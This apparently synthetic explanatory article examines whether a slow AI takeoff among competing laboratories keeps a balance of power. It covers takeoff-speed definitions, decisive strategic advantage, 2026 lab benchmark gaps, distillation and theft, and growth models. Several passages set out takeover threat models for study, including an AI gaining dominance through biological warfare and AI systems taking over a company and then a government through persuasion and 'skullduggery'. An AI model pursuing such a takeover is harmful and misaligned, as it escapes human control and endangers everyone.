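# Slow AI Takeoff with Many Competing Laboratories: Does the Balance of Power Last?

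## What do a slow takeoff and a balance of power mean here?

A frontier laboratory is an organisation that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the best level so far. Several in the United States openly aim to build systems that outperform people at most or all cognitive tasks, as *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes, and some actors in other countries want the same. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. If that period lasts years rather than days, several laboratories may reach each stage at nearly the same time. They might then keep one another in check permanently, but one might also pull ahead, or competition might weaken the careful laboratories and leave the less careful ones. Much depends on how fast AI progresses relative to the gap between rivals.

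### Two measures of takeoff speed

The usual starting point is *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom plotted the intellectual ability of the best machine over time. Takeoff begins when that machine matches a typical adult with the information and tools available in a rich country in 2014. It ends at "strong superintelligence", a level vastly above the combined ability of all humanity. Along the way, the system may pass what Bostrom called the crossover, after which most of its further improvement comes from its own work rather than from human researchers. The process in which AI systems repeatedly do the research that produces better AI systems is called recursive self-improvement.

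Bostrom sorted takeoffs by duration. A slow one takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. The duration limits how people can respond. Decades leave time to negotiate treaties and build ways of enforcing them. Over months, governments can use the institutions they already have but can hardly create new ones, and a project might stay secret. A takeoff that lasts hours could be over before anyone notices it.

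He thought a slow takeoff improbable. His reasoning starts from a simple ratio:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Effort should rise once human-level machines attract money, and rise again after the crossover, when the machines add their own. If recalcitrance holds steady or falls meanwhile, growth becomes explosive. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, set out this argument step by step in *Superintelligence 6* but did not think it held. She thought the most controversial step was the claim that a human-level system either grows explosively before the crossover or is already close to it. A commenter on the post raised the related doubt that a project would probably have used up some of the easy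 gains Bostrom expected at human level, such as reading the whole internet or buying more hardware, before it got there. Language models have since followed roughly that order, becoming capable by first reading much of the web.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test based on economic output rather than human-level ability. As the research group AI Impacts states it, takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling within some four-year interval before the start of the first one-year interval in which it doubles. If the two intervals could overlap, any growing economy would pass, because a year in which output doubles always falls within a four-year period in which it at least doubles. At 3 per cent growth a year, output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes about 19 per cent a year, so even a slow takeoff in this sense would be an economic upheaval.

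The two measures can give different results for the same takeoff. Suppose that world output doubles in the first four years after machines reach human level and doubles again during the sixth year, and that strong superintelligence exists by the end of that year. This takeoff is slow by Christiano's test but moderate by Bostrom's, because it takes six years. Tom Davidson's model, which Scott Alexander discusses in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, has a similar pace. AI goes from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and significantly superhuman systems follow within another year. People had been calling this sort of path slow, but Davidson considers that a misnomer. Alexander compares it to the face of Everest, which has no sudden steps but is still very steep.

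They also cover different periods. Bostrom measures from the arrival of human-level AI, whereas Christiano looks largely at what weaker systems have already done to the world by the time the strongest arrive. A fast takeoff could therefore follow a slow one, with years of AI-driven growth and then a jump within days once systems cross some threshold. That later jump would strain a balance between rivals. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff*, a page of working notes, collects discussions of this case, including Eric Drexler's remark that a fast takeoff would probably begin in a world "already far up the slope of a slow takeoff trajectory". Economic output may also be a poor measure of takeoff speed, because regulation and slow adoption could keep growth ordinary while systems inside the laboratories advance quickly.

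From here on, slow takeoff (or soft takeoff) means a takeoff that happens over years, with large economic effects before the most powerful systems exist. This is close to Christiano's definition, and much faster than what Bostrom means by a slow takeoff.

### Why speed affects the number of contenders

Bostrom began by comparing the length of the takeoff with the gap between the leading project and the next. If takeoff lasts hours, the leader almost certainly finishes before anyone else starts. If it lasts decades, several projects go through it together, and none is ever far enough ahead to overwhelm the others. To estimate the gap, he looked at six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed. The follower was about 49 months behind on the fission bomb, 36 on the fusion bomb, 4 on launching satellites, 1 on launching people, 4 on intercontinental missiles and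 60 on missiles with several separately aimed warheads. By his definitions, all of these lags are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. A takeoff of three or four years would be longer than some of these lags and shorter than others, so the comparison gives little indication of whether the leader would finish before the next project starts.

Other arguments for expecting many contenders rest on how technology usually spreads. Daniel Kokotajlo summarised them in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), though he disagreed, arguing that a lead can still become decisive in a soft takeoff. According to these arguments, it is unrealistic to expect one project to grow explosively on its own, because sudden jumps in technology are rare. Growth would be continuous and involve many projects that trade with and copy one another, and coalitions would form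 against whoever got ahead. Diffusion is the spread of the leader's advances through publication, sale, copying, staff moves or theft. Bostrom accepted that diffusion holds leaders back, but doubted that its effect always grows as the gap widens. A follower who drops too far behind may be unable to use the leader's discoveries at all.

The size of the world economy is another obstacle to a single winner. In a comment under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Christiano argued that if a team with a billion-dollar budget became 10,000 times as productive, it would still have only a modest fraction of world output, and at 1,000 times it would be smaller than the world's militaries. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast change could give someone overwhelming power, especially if it surprised everyone else. Short of that, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Another member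 of the group had objected that a project need not outproduce the whole world, since it could target a well-chosen part of it, such as the armed forces, or steal. Christiano thought it more likely that others would confiscate a dominant firm's assets by force. But his arithmetic depends on the starting budget, and a project that began with $100 billion would need only a hundredth of the productivity increase to reach the same size.

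The shape of a takeoff is also more informative than its length, as Bostrom showed with an example. A project takes nine months to go from human level to the crossover, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. Its nearest rival starts six months later, so when the leader finishes, the rival is still three months short of its own crossover. The *lead* (the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current level) has stayed at six months, but the *capability gap* (how much more able the leader's AI is at a given moment) has become enormous.

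If the same timetable takes four years, with the crossover after three, a rival six months behind is six months past its own crossover when the leader finishes, and has six months left. The rival is in a far better position than before, even though the leader's lead is the same. Whether it is close enough to defend itself depends on how fast capability grows in those last six months.

### When an advantage becomes decisive

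Bostrom called a large enough gap a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning that the leader's technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The definition covers what the leader could do, not whether it would suppress its competitors and form a *singleton*, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. *Demonstrating Restraint*, which is about states, adds duration to the definition. The holder must be able to secure the outcomes it prefers across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. According to the paper, it is deeply uncertain whether such an advantage is technically possible, but foreign governments might still be extremely worried about it.

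How much of an advantage advanced AI gives depends on how far behind competitors are. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that very advanced AI might give a decisive advantage over competitors with today's systems but not over those only slightly behind. Slow progress in robotics could also delay the weapons manufacturing that domination might require. If this is right, domination is fairly unlikely in a slow takeoff where rivals stay close.

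The opposing argument is that a small edge can be enough where attack is easier than defence. In *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, Kaj Sotala gives the example of an AI that is better at biological warfare than anyone is at defending against it, but only moderately good at logistics and production. It would not need to be vastly more intelligent than its opponents, but it would need a way to keep running after the attack, which would be difficult if its electricity came from power stations with human staff. The disagreement is therefore partly about military conditions, since the same gap in ability could be harmless or fatal depending on how long a defender has to respond and how much the attacker still needs from the people it attacks.

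An outcome is *unipolar* if one actor ends up in control, and *multipolar* if several remain and none can dominate the rest. A multipolar outcome can still be unequal. One laboratory could have the best model and most of the customers, as long as others could stop it from dictating to them.

### Three courses and four kinds of elimination

Laboratories differ in how much safety they will give up, or how far they will act against rivals, in order to gain ground. Call those more willing to do so aggressive and those less willing cautious. A slow takeoff with many laboratories could then run in three broad directions:

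- Several laboratories, some of them cautious, stay close enough that none can dominate. This is a lasting balance.
- One laboratory pulls away from the others, possibly as far as a decisive strategic advantage.
- Several laboratories survive, but only aggressive ones.

Counting the surviving laboratories would not distinguish a lasting balance from a contest that only the aggressive ones survive, since both are multipolar. Yet someone who hopes that competition will keep AI developers honest presumably wants cautious ones to be among the survivors. Issawiki quotes Christiano's worry that in a slow takeoff, a group that uses its AI only in very restricted ways will not be able to take any decisive action, because other actors will already have AI that is nearly as good. Close competition protects everyone from a dominant leader, but it also leaves each laboratory less room for caution. Issawiki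 replies that the strongest systems might still be much better than their predecessors, in which case whoever has them keeps some freedom.

"Elimination" is a loose word for what might happen to the cautious, and it covers at least four different events.

- Closure or takeover. The laboratory runs out of money, or a richer rival buys it. A state may also absorb it: Bostrom expected governments to try to nationalise any project on their territory that they thought close to takeoff.
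- Irrelevance. The laboratory stays open but falls so far behind that its choices no longer affect the outcome.
- Forcible disabling. Someone stops the laboratory's work by attack or sabotage. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) the attacker is the winner, which uses a decisive advantage to halt all other AI programmes. The blow could also come from behind, since *Against racing to AGI* warns that nations facing defeat might resort to sabotage or even missile strikes.
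- Conversion. The laboratory survives, and may prosper, by giving up its caution.

People often take an argument for one of these as an argument for another. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that speeding up is plausibly the best choice whatever competitors do, because a company that accelerates may capture the whole market if the others hold back, and one that holds back becomes obsolete if the others accelerate. This is an argument about irrelevance, but the paper's example is OpenAI, a non-profit that restructured into a "capped-profit" entity in 2019 and then into a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated public purpose) in 2025, to remove limits on its fundraising. OpenAI did not become obsolete. Its case is at most partial evidence of elimination by conversion, because a laboratory can change its legal form without changing how carefully it tests its models.

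It also matters whether the competitors are companies or states. Companies can go bankrupt or merge, which states rarely do, and states can use force in ways that companies mostly can't. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that analysts since Thucydides have seen uneven growth among states, and the power shifts it brings, as a cause of war, and it warns that AI could leave governments unsure where the balance lies. The two balances can also change separately. If Washington nationalised and merged every American laboratory, the balance between companies would end, but the one between the United States and China might continue or even become closer.

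Later in a takeoff, the competitors may be the AI systems themselves, with selection favouring the more expansionist ones. Bostrom pointed out that, unlike a company or state, an AI need not have parts with interests of their own, so a rival would find no disgruntled employees to poach or bribe. In competition between human organisations, leaks through such employees help followers stay close to the leader.

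## How close are the leading laboratories to one another?

In November 2026, the best public models from OpenAI and Google were within five points of Anthropic's on a widely used index of ability, and about a week behind by release date. Meta and the best Chinese models that anyone can download were probably a few months behind. These comparisons cover only released models, and the leading laboratories also have stronger ones that they have not released.

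### Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta

The testing company Artificial Analysis scores models on its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. In the current version, introduced in October, knowledge work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning each count for a quarter (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score of 74 models, at 65 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). In mid-November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second, with about 62, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked third, with 60 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

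One can convert a gap in points into time by looking up when another laboratory first released an equally good model. Anthropic's Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, was the first public model to score 62 or more. Artificial Analysis published GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 62 on 17 November, so OpenAI was about a week behind. Google was no further behind, because Carbon scored 60 and the top score on the list in late October was 58, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. But this method measures only past gaps, and nobody can yet measure how long OpenAI and Google will need to reach 65.

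Meta's position is less clear. In October its Muse Wonder Full had the best result of any model on one of the nine tests. But Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places overall, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50, so Meta was at least eight points behind the leader. In September, on an older version of the index, Artificial Analysis scored Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 48, just below the 50 for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had launched in June. This suggests a lag of about three months.

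The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on this index, beating the previous high of 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October, which Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described as the closest Google had been to the frontier since February. By 26 November, the commentator Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, had listed Anthropic and OpenAI as tied at 174. If he was using Epoch's index, as the matching figure for Anthropic suggests, OpenAI gained five points in under three weeks.

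Small differences in score between the leading models mean little. Bogaart and colleagues put the probability that GPT-6 Astra is really more capable than Opus 5.5 at only 72 per cent. The order also depends on the choice of tests. On 3 September, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put the model five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. The company then replaced its coding test with a harder one and added a test of office workflows, and the two models tied. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra was ahead in mathematics and behind in software engineering (*GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*), so changing the weight given to each subject can change its rank. In late November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and finance.

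The amount of computation a user pays for affects a model's score more than which leading laboratory built it. Opus 5.5 scores 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which costs ten times as much per task. That 23-point range is several times the gap between the top three laboratories.

### How often first place changes hands

OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in March 2024, OpenAI retook the lead that September with o1-preview, the first of its "reasoning" models, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro topped most public rankings in November 2025. OpenAI was first again by April 2026, and Anthropic was first again in June. The lead therefore changed at least five times in under four years, and a more detailed count would give a higher number.

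The 2026 margins come from Artificial Analysis. Those for April are from its *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), those for June are from its announcement of Fable 5, and those for the autumn are from the reports already mentioned.

| 2026 | First | Best model from another laboratory | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI), 60 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) and Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic), 57 | 3 |
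| June | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Not named | Nearly 5 |
| Early September | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic), 66 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), 61 | 5 |
| September, revised tests | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, 53 | Tie | 0 |
| October, revised again | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), 58 | GPT-6 Astra, 57 | 1 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic), 65 | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI), 62 | 3 |

Scores from different versions of the index are not comparable, but the margins have no obvious trend. Since 2023, the time a leader goes unchallenged has fallen from about a year to weeks or a few months. But Anthropic has been first or tied for first on this index at every one of these points since June, so the lead may be changing hands less often than the stream of new models suggests.

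### Open-weight models and China

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, whereas the developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and sells access. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American, so comparing open and closed models also roughly compares the two countries.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long ago a public closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on a long-running scale from Artificial Analysis. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which scored 337 compared with 368 for Fable 5.2. Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until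 a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December.

Other estimates are mostly longer. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months, or eight points, since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, using data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model completes about half the time. Mozilla estimates that closed models' time horizon doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead means they can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can. It estimates that open models' time horizon doubles every 3.9 months, and if both trends held, open models would catch up in about eleven months.

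That projection deserves little weight, because the time horizon is a very noisy measure at the frontier. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimates Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the closed models' rate of growth, that interval covers about 20 months of progress. Some of the error is common to all models that take the same tests, so comparisons between models are more precise, but probably not precise enough to measure a gap of four months. In METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

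The lag is longer in cybersecurity, which matters more than most skills if rivals might attack one another. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with earlier closed models. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the previous version, GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" in this field than the strongest closed American models. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Amodei runs a competitor, but the lower end of his range overlaps with the upper end of the independent estimates.

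Whether the gap between open and closed models has narrowed depends on the tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses Artificial Analysis's index and finds that the gap peaked at nearly ten months in December 2024 and then fell to between two and three and a half months. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds instead that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, and grew afterwards. In the second analysis, open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

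Developers can train on public test questions, by accident or on purpose, so the private results are probably more accurate. Consistent with this, the gap between the best closed and open models on the Intelligence Index grew from 3 points to 12 in October, when Artificial Analysis moved most of the index to private questions or answers. Some of that increase may just reflect harder tests. But an earlier Epoch AI estimate put the gap at three months, compared with four now, so the gap shows little sign of closing during 2026.

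### How followers catch up

Followers can do much of the work themselves, but they also learn from the leader in at least four ways.

The oldest way for laboratories to learn from one another is to read what others publish. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in a 2017 paper, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on it the next year. The leading American laboratories now publish much less about their best models, and OpenAI's report on GPT-4 left out its size and architecture. Open-weight developers still explain a good deal. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) compares the designs of ten models from January and February alone. One of them, Z.ai's GLM-5, processes long texts with less computation by using a method that DeepSeek had published a few months before. Publication therefore probably now helps followers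 learn more from one another than from the leader.

People also take knowledge with them when they change jobs, which can include unpublished findings such as which experiments failed. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, and about three years later its model overtook GPT-4. Researchers from Meta helped found the French company Mistral in 2023, in what SemiAnalysis calls an "exodus".

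In *distillation*, a developer puts many questions to a stronger model, records the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. The developer doesn't need access to the stronger model's weights. In March 2023, Stanford researchers made a model called Alpaca for less than $600 by training a small Meta model on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. Alpaca imitated the larger model's style well but was much less capable overall. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Even if true, the accusation does not show how much of these companies' progress came from distillation.

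Theft is the hardest to measure, since a successful thief may leave no trace. In one known case, the Google engineer Linwei Ding copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers while secretly working with companies in China, and a US jury convicted him in January 2026. Files like these could save a rival years of design work, but the rival would still have to make the chips and build the data centres. Stolen model weights would be useful sooner, because the thief could run the model on hardware it already had.

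### Unreleased models

All of the measured gaps are based on release dates, but as Raschka notes, a laboratory may have had a model for months before releasing it. In late April 2026 the public ranking had OpenAI first and Anthropic three points behind. Anthropic already had Claude Mythos Preview, though it was not on general sale. AISI counted that model and GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen. In June Anthropic launched Fable 5, its first public model of that class, and took a lead of nearly five points over the next laboratory. The April ranking therefore underestimated Anthropic, and may have put the two companies in the wrong order.

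The delay between developing a model and releasing it can be much longer than the gap between rival laboratories' public releases. METR (2026) recorded its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Anthropic released the model on 9 November, together with Fable 5.2, a version with stronger safeguards. The delay was therefore at least 47 days, whereas OpenAI's public lag behind Fable 5.2 was about eight days.

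OpenAI and Google also hold back models, so the true gap between the three could be larger or smaller than the public one. The bias is easier to predict for followers outside this group, which look closer to the frontier than they are if they release their best models quickly while the leaders wait. Followers also need to query a model to distil it, so longer release delays would cut off one of their ways of catching up.

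### Comparison with Cold War lags

Three of the six Cold War lags in Bostrom's table were four months or less (satellites, crewed spaceflight and intercontinental missiles), and the other three were three to five years. American and Chinese AI are roughly three to seven months apart, which is close to the shorter lags. The table has no comparable figure for the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI, because Bostrom compared countries rather than competing projects within one country.

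His figures also differ from gaps between AI models because each is the time between two countries' first success at a fixed task, such as putting a satellite into orbit, while the leading AI model keeps improving. On Mozilla's figures, an AI model four months behind is limited to tasks little more than half as long as the leader's, whereas a country four months behind in satellites had a later first launch.

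Stolen knowledge can sometimes do little to shorten a lag, as the fission bomb shows. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed detailed bomb designs from Los Alamos to Soviet intelligence in 1945, but the Soviet Union did not test its own bomb until August 1949, largely because it had to find uranium and build reactors to make plutonium. An AI laboratory that has the leader's methods but not enough chips is in a similar position. A laboratory that had a copy of the leader's weights and enough chips to run them could close most of the gap in days.

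## Does a lead grow or shrink as progress speeds up?

As Bostrom's example showed, a constant lead can become a much wider capability gap when AI progress speeds up. But faster progress makes the lead harder to keep, at least when most of that progress reaches everyone. Kokotajlo's 2019 case for a decisive advantage in a soft takeoff relied on the widening gap. He later withdrew it because he had overlooked that the lead could shrink.

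### Kokotajlo's argument and his retraction

Christiano had said that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo took this as his premise and reasoned as follows:

1. In the industrial era, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have taken over the world.
2. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between 3 years and 0.3 years should be enough.
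3. A leading AI project could build up such a lead by hoarding its own discoveries while using everything that others make public.
4. So even in a soft takeoff, the chance that a single project or AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage is at least 30 per cent.

His evidence for the first step was military. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after iron-hulled steamships arrived, and fighter planes would easily beat those built 30 years earlier. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90 per cent chance of beating the entire world of 1910. But nobody got that far ahead, because several great powers advanced together and kept one another in check.

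The 30-year figure is doubtful. German tanks needed fuel, munitions and spare parts in quantities that the economy of 1910 did not produce. A large technological lead can also win battles without giving lasting control. The United States had far better technology than the Taliban for twenty years and still failed to keep them from power.

The third step depends on secrecy. Industrial-era England passed laws to keep its new technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs still got blueprints and expertise out. Kokotajlo thought an AI company could do better, since it is much smaller than a national economy, would need to keep its secrets for only a few years, and would face leakers and spies who still worked at roughly human speed. He also thought the company would not have to sell its discoveries to survive, because investors and parent companies already tolerated years of losses. In his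 scenario, the leader starts a year ahead and leaks cut this to six months, which he equated with 15 to 150 years in the industrial era. At the speeds he had assumed, a six-month lead would equal only 5 to 50 years, so only the upper part of the range reaches his 30-year mark.

Kokotajlo (2021) retracted his earlier argument that January in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA is short for decisive strategic advantage), explaining that he had confused leads measured in ideas with leads measured in time. Suppose a field produces 100 ideas a year and the leader has 300 that nobody else has. Its rivals need three years to catch up. If everyone then works ten times faster, the rivals need less than four months, and the leader would have to hoard 3,000 ideas to stay three years ahead. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as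 hard as stretching a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

He illustrated the point with two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first. At an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, the first car is 13.5 metres ahead when the second sets off, and 90 metres ahead once both have reached 30 metres per second. A race between projects would follow this pattern if each kept all its ideas to itself.

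Real AI projects draw on many of the same discoveries. If the leader makes only 10 per cent of its new discoveries itself and takes the rest from public sources, then 90 per cent of its acceleration comes from work that speeds up its rival equally. The capability gap between them grows slightly, but the time the rival needs to reach the leader's current level shrinks dramatically.

The lead a project needs and the lead it has may then shrink together. If the lead it needs falls from 30 years to 3 and the lead it has falls from 3 years to 0.3, the project is no closer to domination than before. A commenter suggested that the ability to dominate should depend on the lead in ideas, and Kokotajlo replied that this might be the better model. In that case, the share of progress that the leader makes alone matters most. He still thought that a corporation with 30 per cent of the strategically relevant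 research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough to dominate, though he did not calculate this. He also thought that a decisive advantage was probably more likely than in earlier periods of rapid change, because leaks and spying would not speed up as much as AI progress.

According to the same review, Christiano accepted that a major world power might pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this could take less time as progress accelerates, but he did not think the same of smaller entities such as companies. Kokotajlo answered that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company taking over the US government through technologically enhanced lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery" rather than war, usually after its own AI systems had taken over the company. Such a takeover would need much less economic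 power than a war. It would depend instead on how persuasive the AI was and whether officials noticed in time to stop it.

### What a three-month lead is worth

If both laboratories follow the same path, one can calculate the capability gap directly:

Capability gap = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

With a fixed lead of three months, the results are:

| Time for capability to double | Doublings in three months | Leader's capability compared with follower's |
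|---|---|---|
| Six months | 0.5 | 1.4 times |
| One month | 3 | 8 times |
| One week | 13 | About 8,000 times |

Closed models' time horizon currently doubles about every five and a half months, close to the pace in the first row. At that pace, a follower three months behind can compete for most purposes, but at the pace in the last row it may not be able to.

How much an 8,000-fold gap matters depends on how progress is measured. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo rating scale. The same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a player of fixed strength. The gap in the table rises from 1.4 to 8,000, but on a scale that counts doublings it rises from 0.5 to 13, which sounds much less alarming.

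Suppose that capability means *effective compute*, which combines the amount of computing power with how efficiently the software uses it. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that a thousandfold increase in effective compute has produced one improvement as large as that from GPT-3 to GPT-4. An 8,000-fold gap would then equal about 1.3 such improvements, and an 8-fold gap less than a third of one. The larger gap would give the leading laboratory an enormous commercial advantage, but it isn't clear that the laboratory could defeat all the others.

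A short lead can matter even if progress does not keep accelerating. Ord considers a case in which AI research runs at a steady ten times the pace of human researchers alone, so each year brings a decade of progress. A rival three months behind would then lack two and a half years of progress at the human pace. For comparison, GPT-4 was the best public model two and a half years before GPT-5.5 led the public ranking in April 2026.

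### When larger economies grow faster

Tom Davidson made a similar argument about economic output in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He asked whether the country that leads in AI could dominate the others without attacking them, simply by growing faster.

Recent economic growth has been roughly exponential. If two countries grow at the same percentage rate, their relative size stays constant. Davidson expects the growth rate itself to rise once AI and robots can do both mental and physical work, because a country could then invest its output in making more workers, which would produce more output. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth significantly.

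He illustrates the idea with a hyperbolic equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is the time since then, and k is a constant. The growth rate equals k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. As t approaches 1/(kY₀), the denominator approaches zero and output grows without limit.

A rival that starts at half the leader's size has a denominator of one half at that moment, so it has only doubled. It has just reached the size at which the leader began. If the leader starts with an output of 100, the two develop like this:

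| Share of the time until the leader's curve turns vertical | Leader's output | Rival's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| 50 per cent | 200 | 67 | 3 |
| 90 per cent | 1,000 | 91 | 11 |
| 99 per cent | 10,000 | 99 | 101 |

The cars on the motorway behave in the same way. If the leader's initial growth rate is 3 per cent a year, its curve turns vertical after about 33 years. The rival follows the same curve 33 years later, so the lead in time never changes. Nearly all of the divergence comes at the end. Halfway through the leader's 33 years, the ratio between the two has grown only from two to three.

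The argument does not depend on output becoming infinite, which is impossible in reality. Suppose one country's output is 50 per cent larger than another's and both grow at 3 per cent a year, which puts the larger one about 14 years ahead. If both later reach a stage at which output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, which makes the leader's economy 128 times as large.

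### Trade, supply chains and precedent

Davidson then considers several objections to his own argument, the simplest of which is trade. The equation describes self-contained economies, whereas trading partners grow partly by using one another's products and ideas. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading and the other countries traded among themselves, they would be the larger economy and would outgrow it. A single country or trading bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

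Forethought's article suggests that the United States could pass this threshold. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold, from about 1 per cent in 1500 to 8 per cent in 1900, a period that included the Industrial Revolution. A similar rise relative to everyone else would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The precedent is weak, because Britain's rise took four centuries and ended far below half. A bloc is more plausible, because the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

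No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could make its own. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. A country with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards, and if its output then doubled every year, or even every week, the country would soon recover its losses. It could also threaten to stop trading to negotiate better terms, or withdraw from trade gradually.

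But a break in trade would probably hurt some countries more than others. A country that leads in AI is unusually dependent on chips, so it could lose more than its rivals if the chip supply chain broke. Its share might then fall below half just when it needed a majority.

The objection from precedent is that the winning bloc could itself split in the same way. If 100 people each control 1 per cent of output, 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson replies that members might take the risk, share an ideology that makes a later split unlikely, or use AI to make binding promises. A single country also has a government that can stop half of its economy from breaking away. This last reply is persuasive for countries but does not apply to an alliance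 of them, which can reach the 50 per cent threshold most easily.

If a country did get far ahead, it might be able to turn its temporary lead in technology into a permanent lead in resources. Other countries would normally catch up once the leader approached the limits of technology. But less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a country that produced 90 per cent of world output might claim a similar share of the energy and materials in the solar system before the others could get there.

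Economic size alone does not give a country control over others. The US economy is already about a thousand times as large as North Korea's, yet the US cannot dictate to North Korea, which has nuclear weapons. To gain a decisive strategic advantage, the country with the larger economy would also have to overcome such defences, and Davidson deliberately leaves military questions aside.

### Whether copying keeps pace

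The objection Davidson finds most convincing is that technology spreads from the leader to its rivals. Copying foreign technology is partly why Japan and China grew faster than the United States for much of the late twentieth century. OpenAI's announcement of its reasoning model o1, which included a graph of performance improving with more computation, made similar systems much easier to build. Rivals can also learn from physical products by buying a robot or chip and taking it apart.

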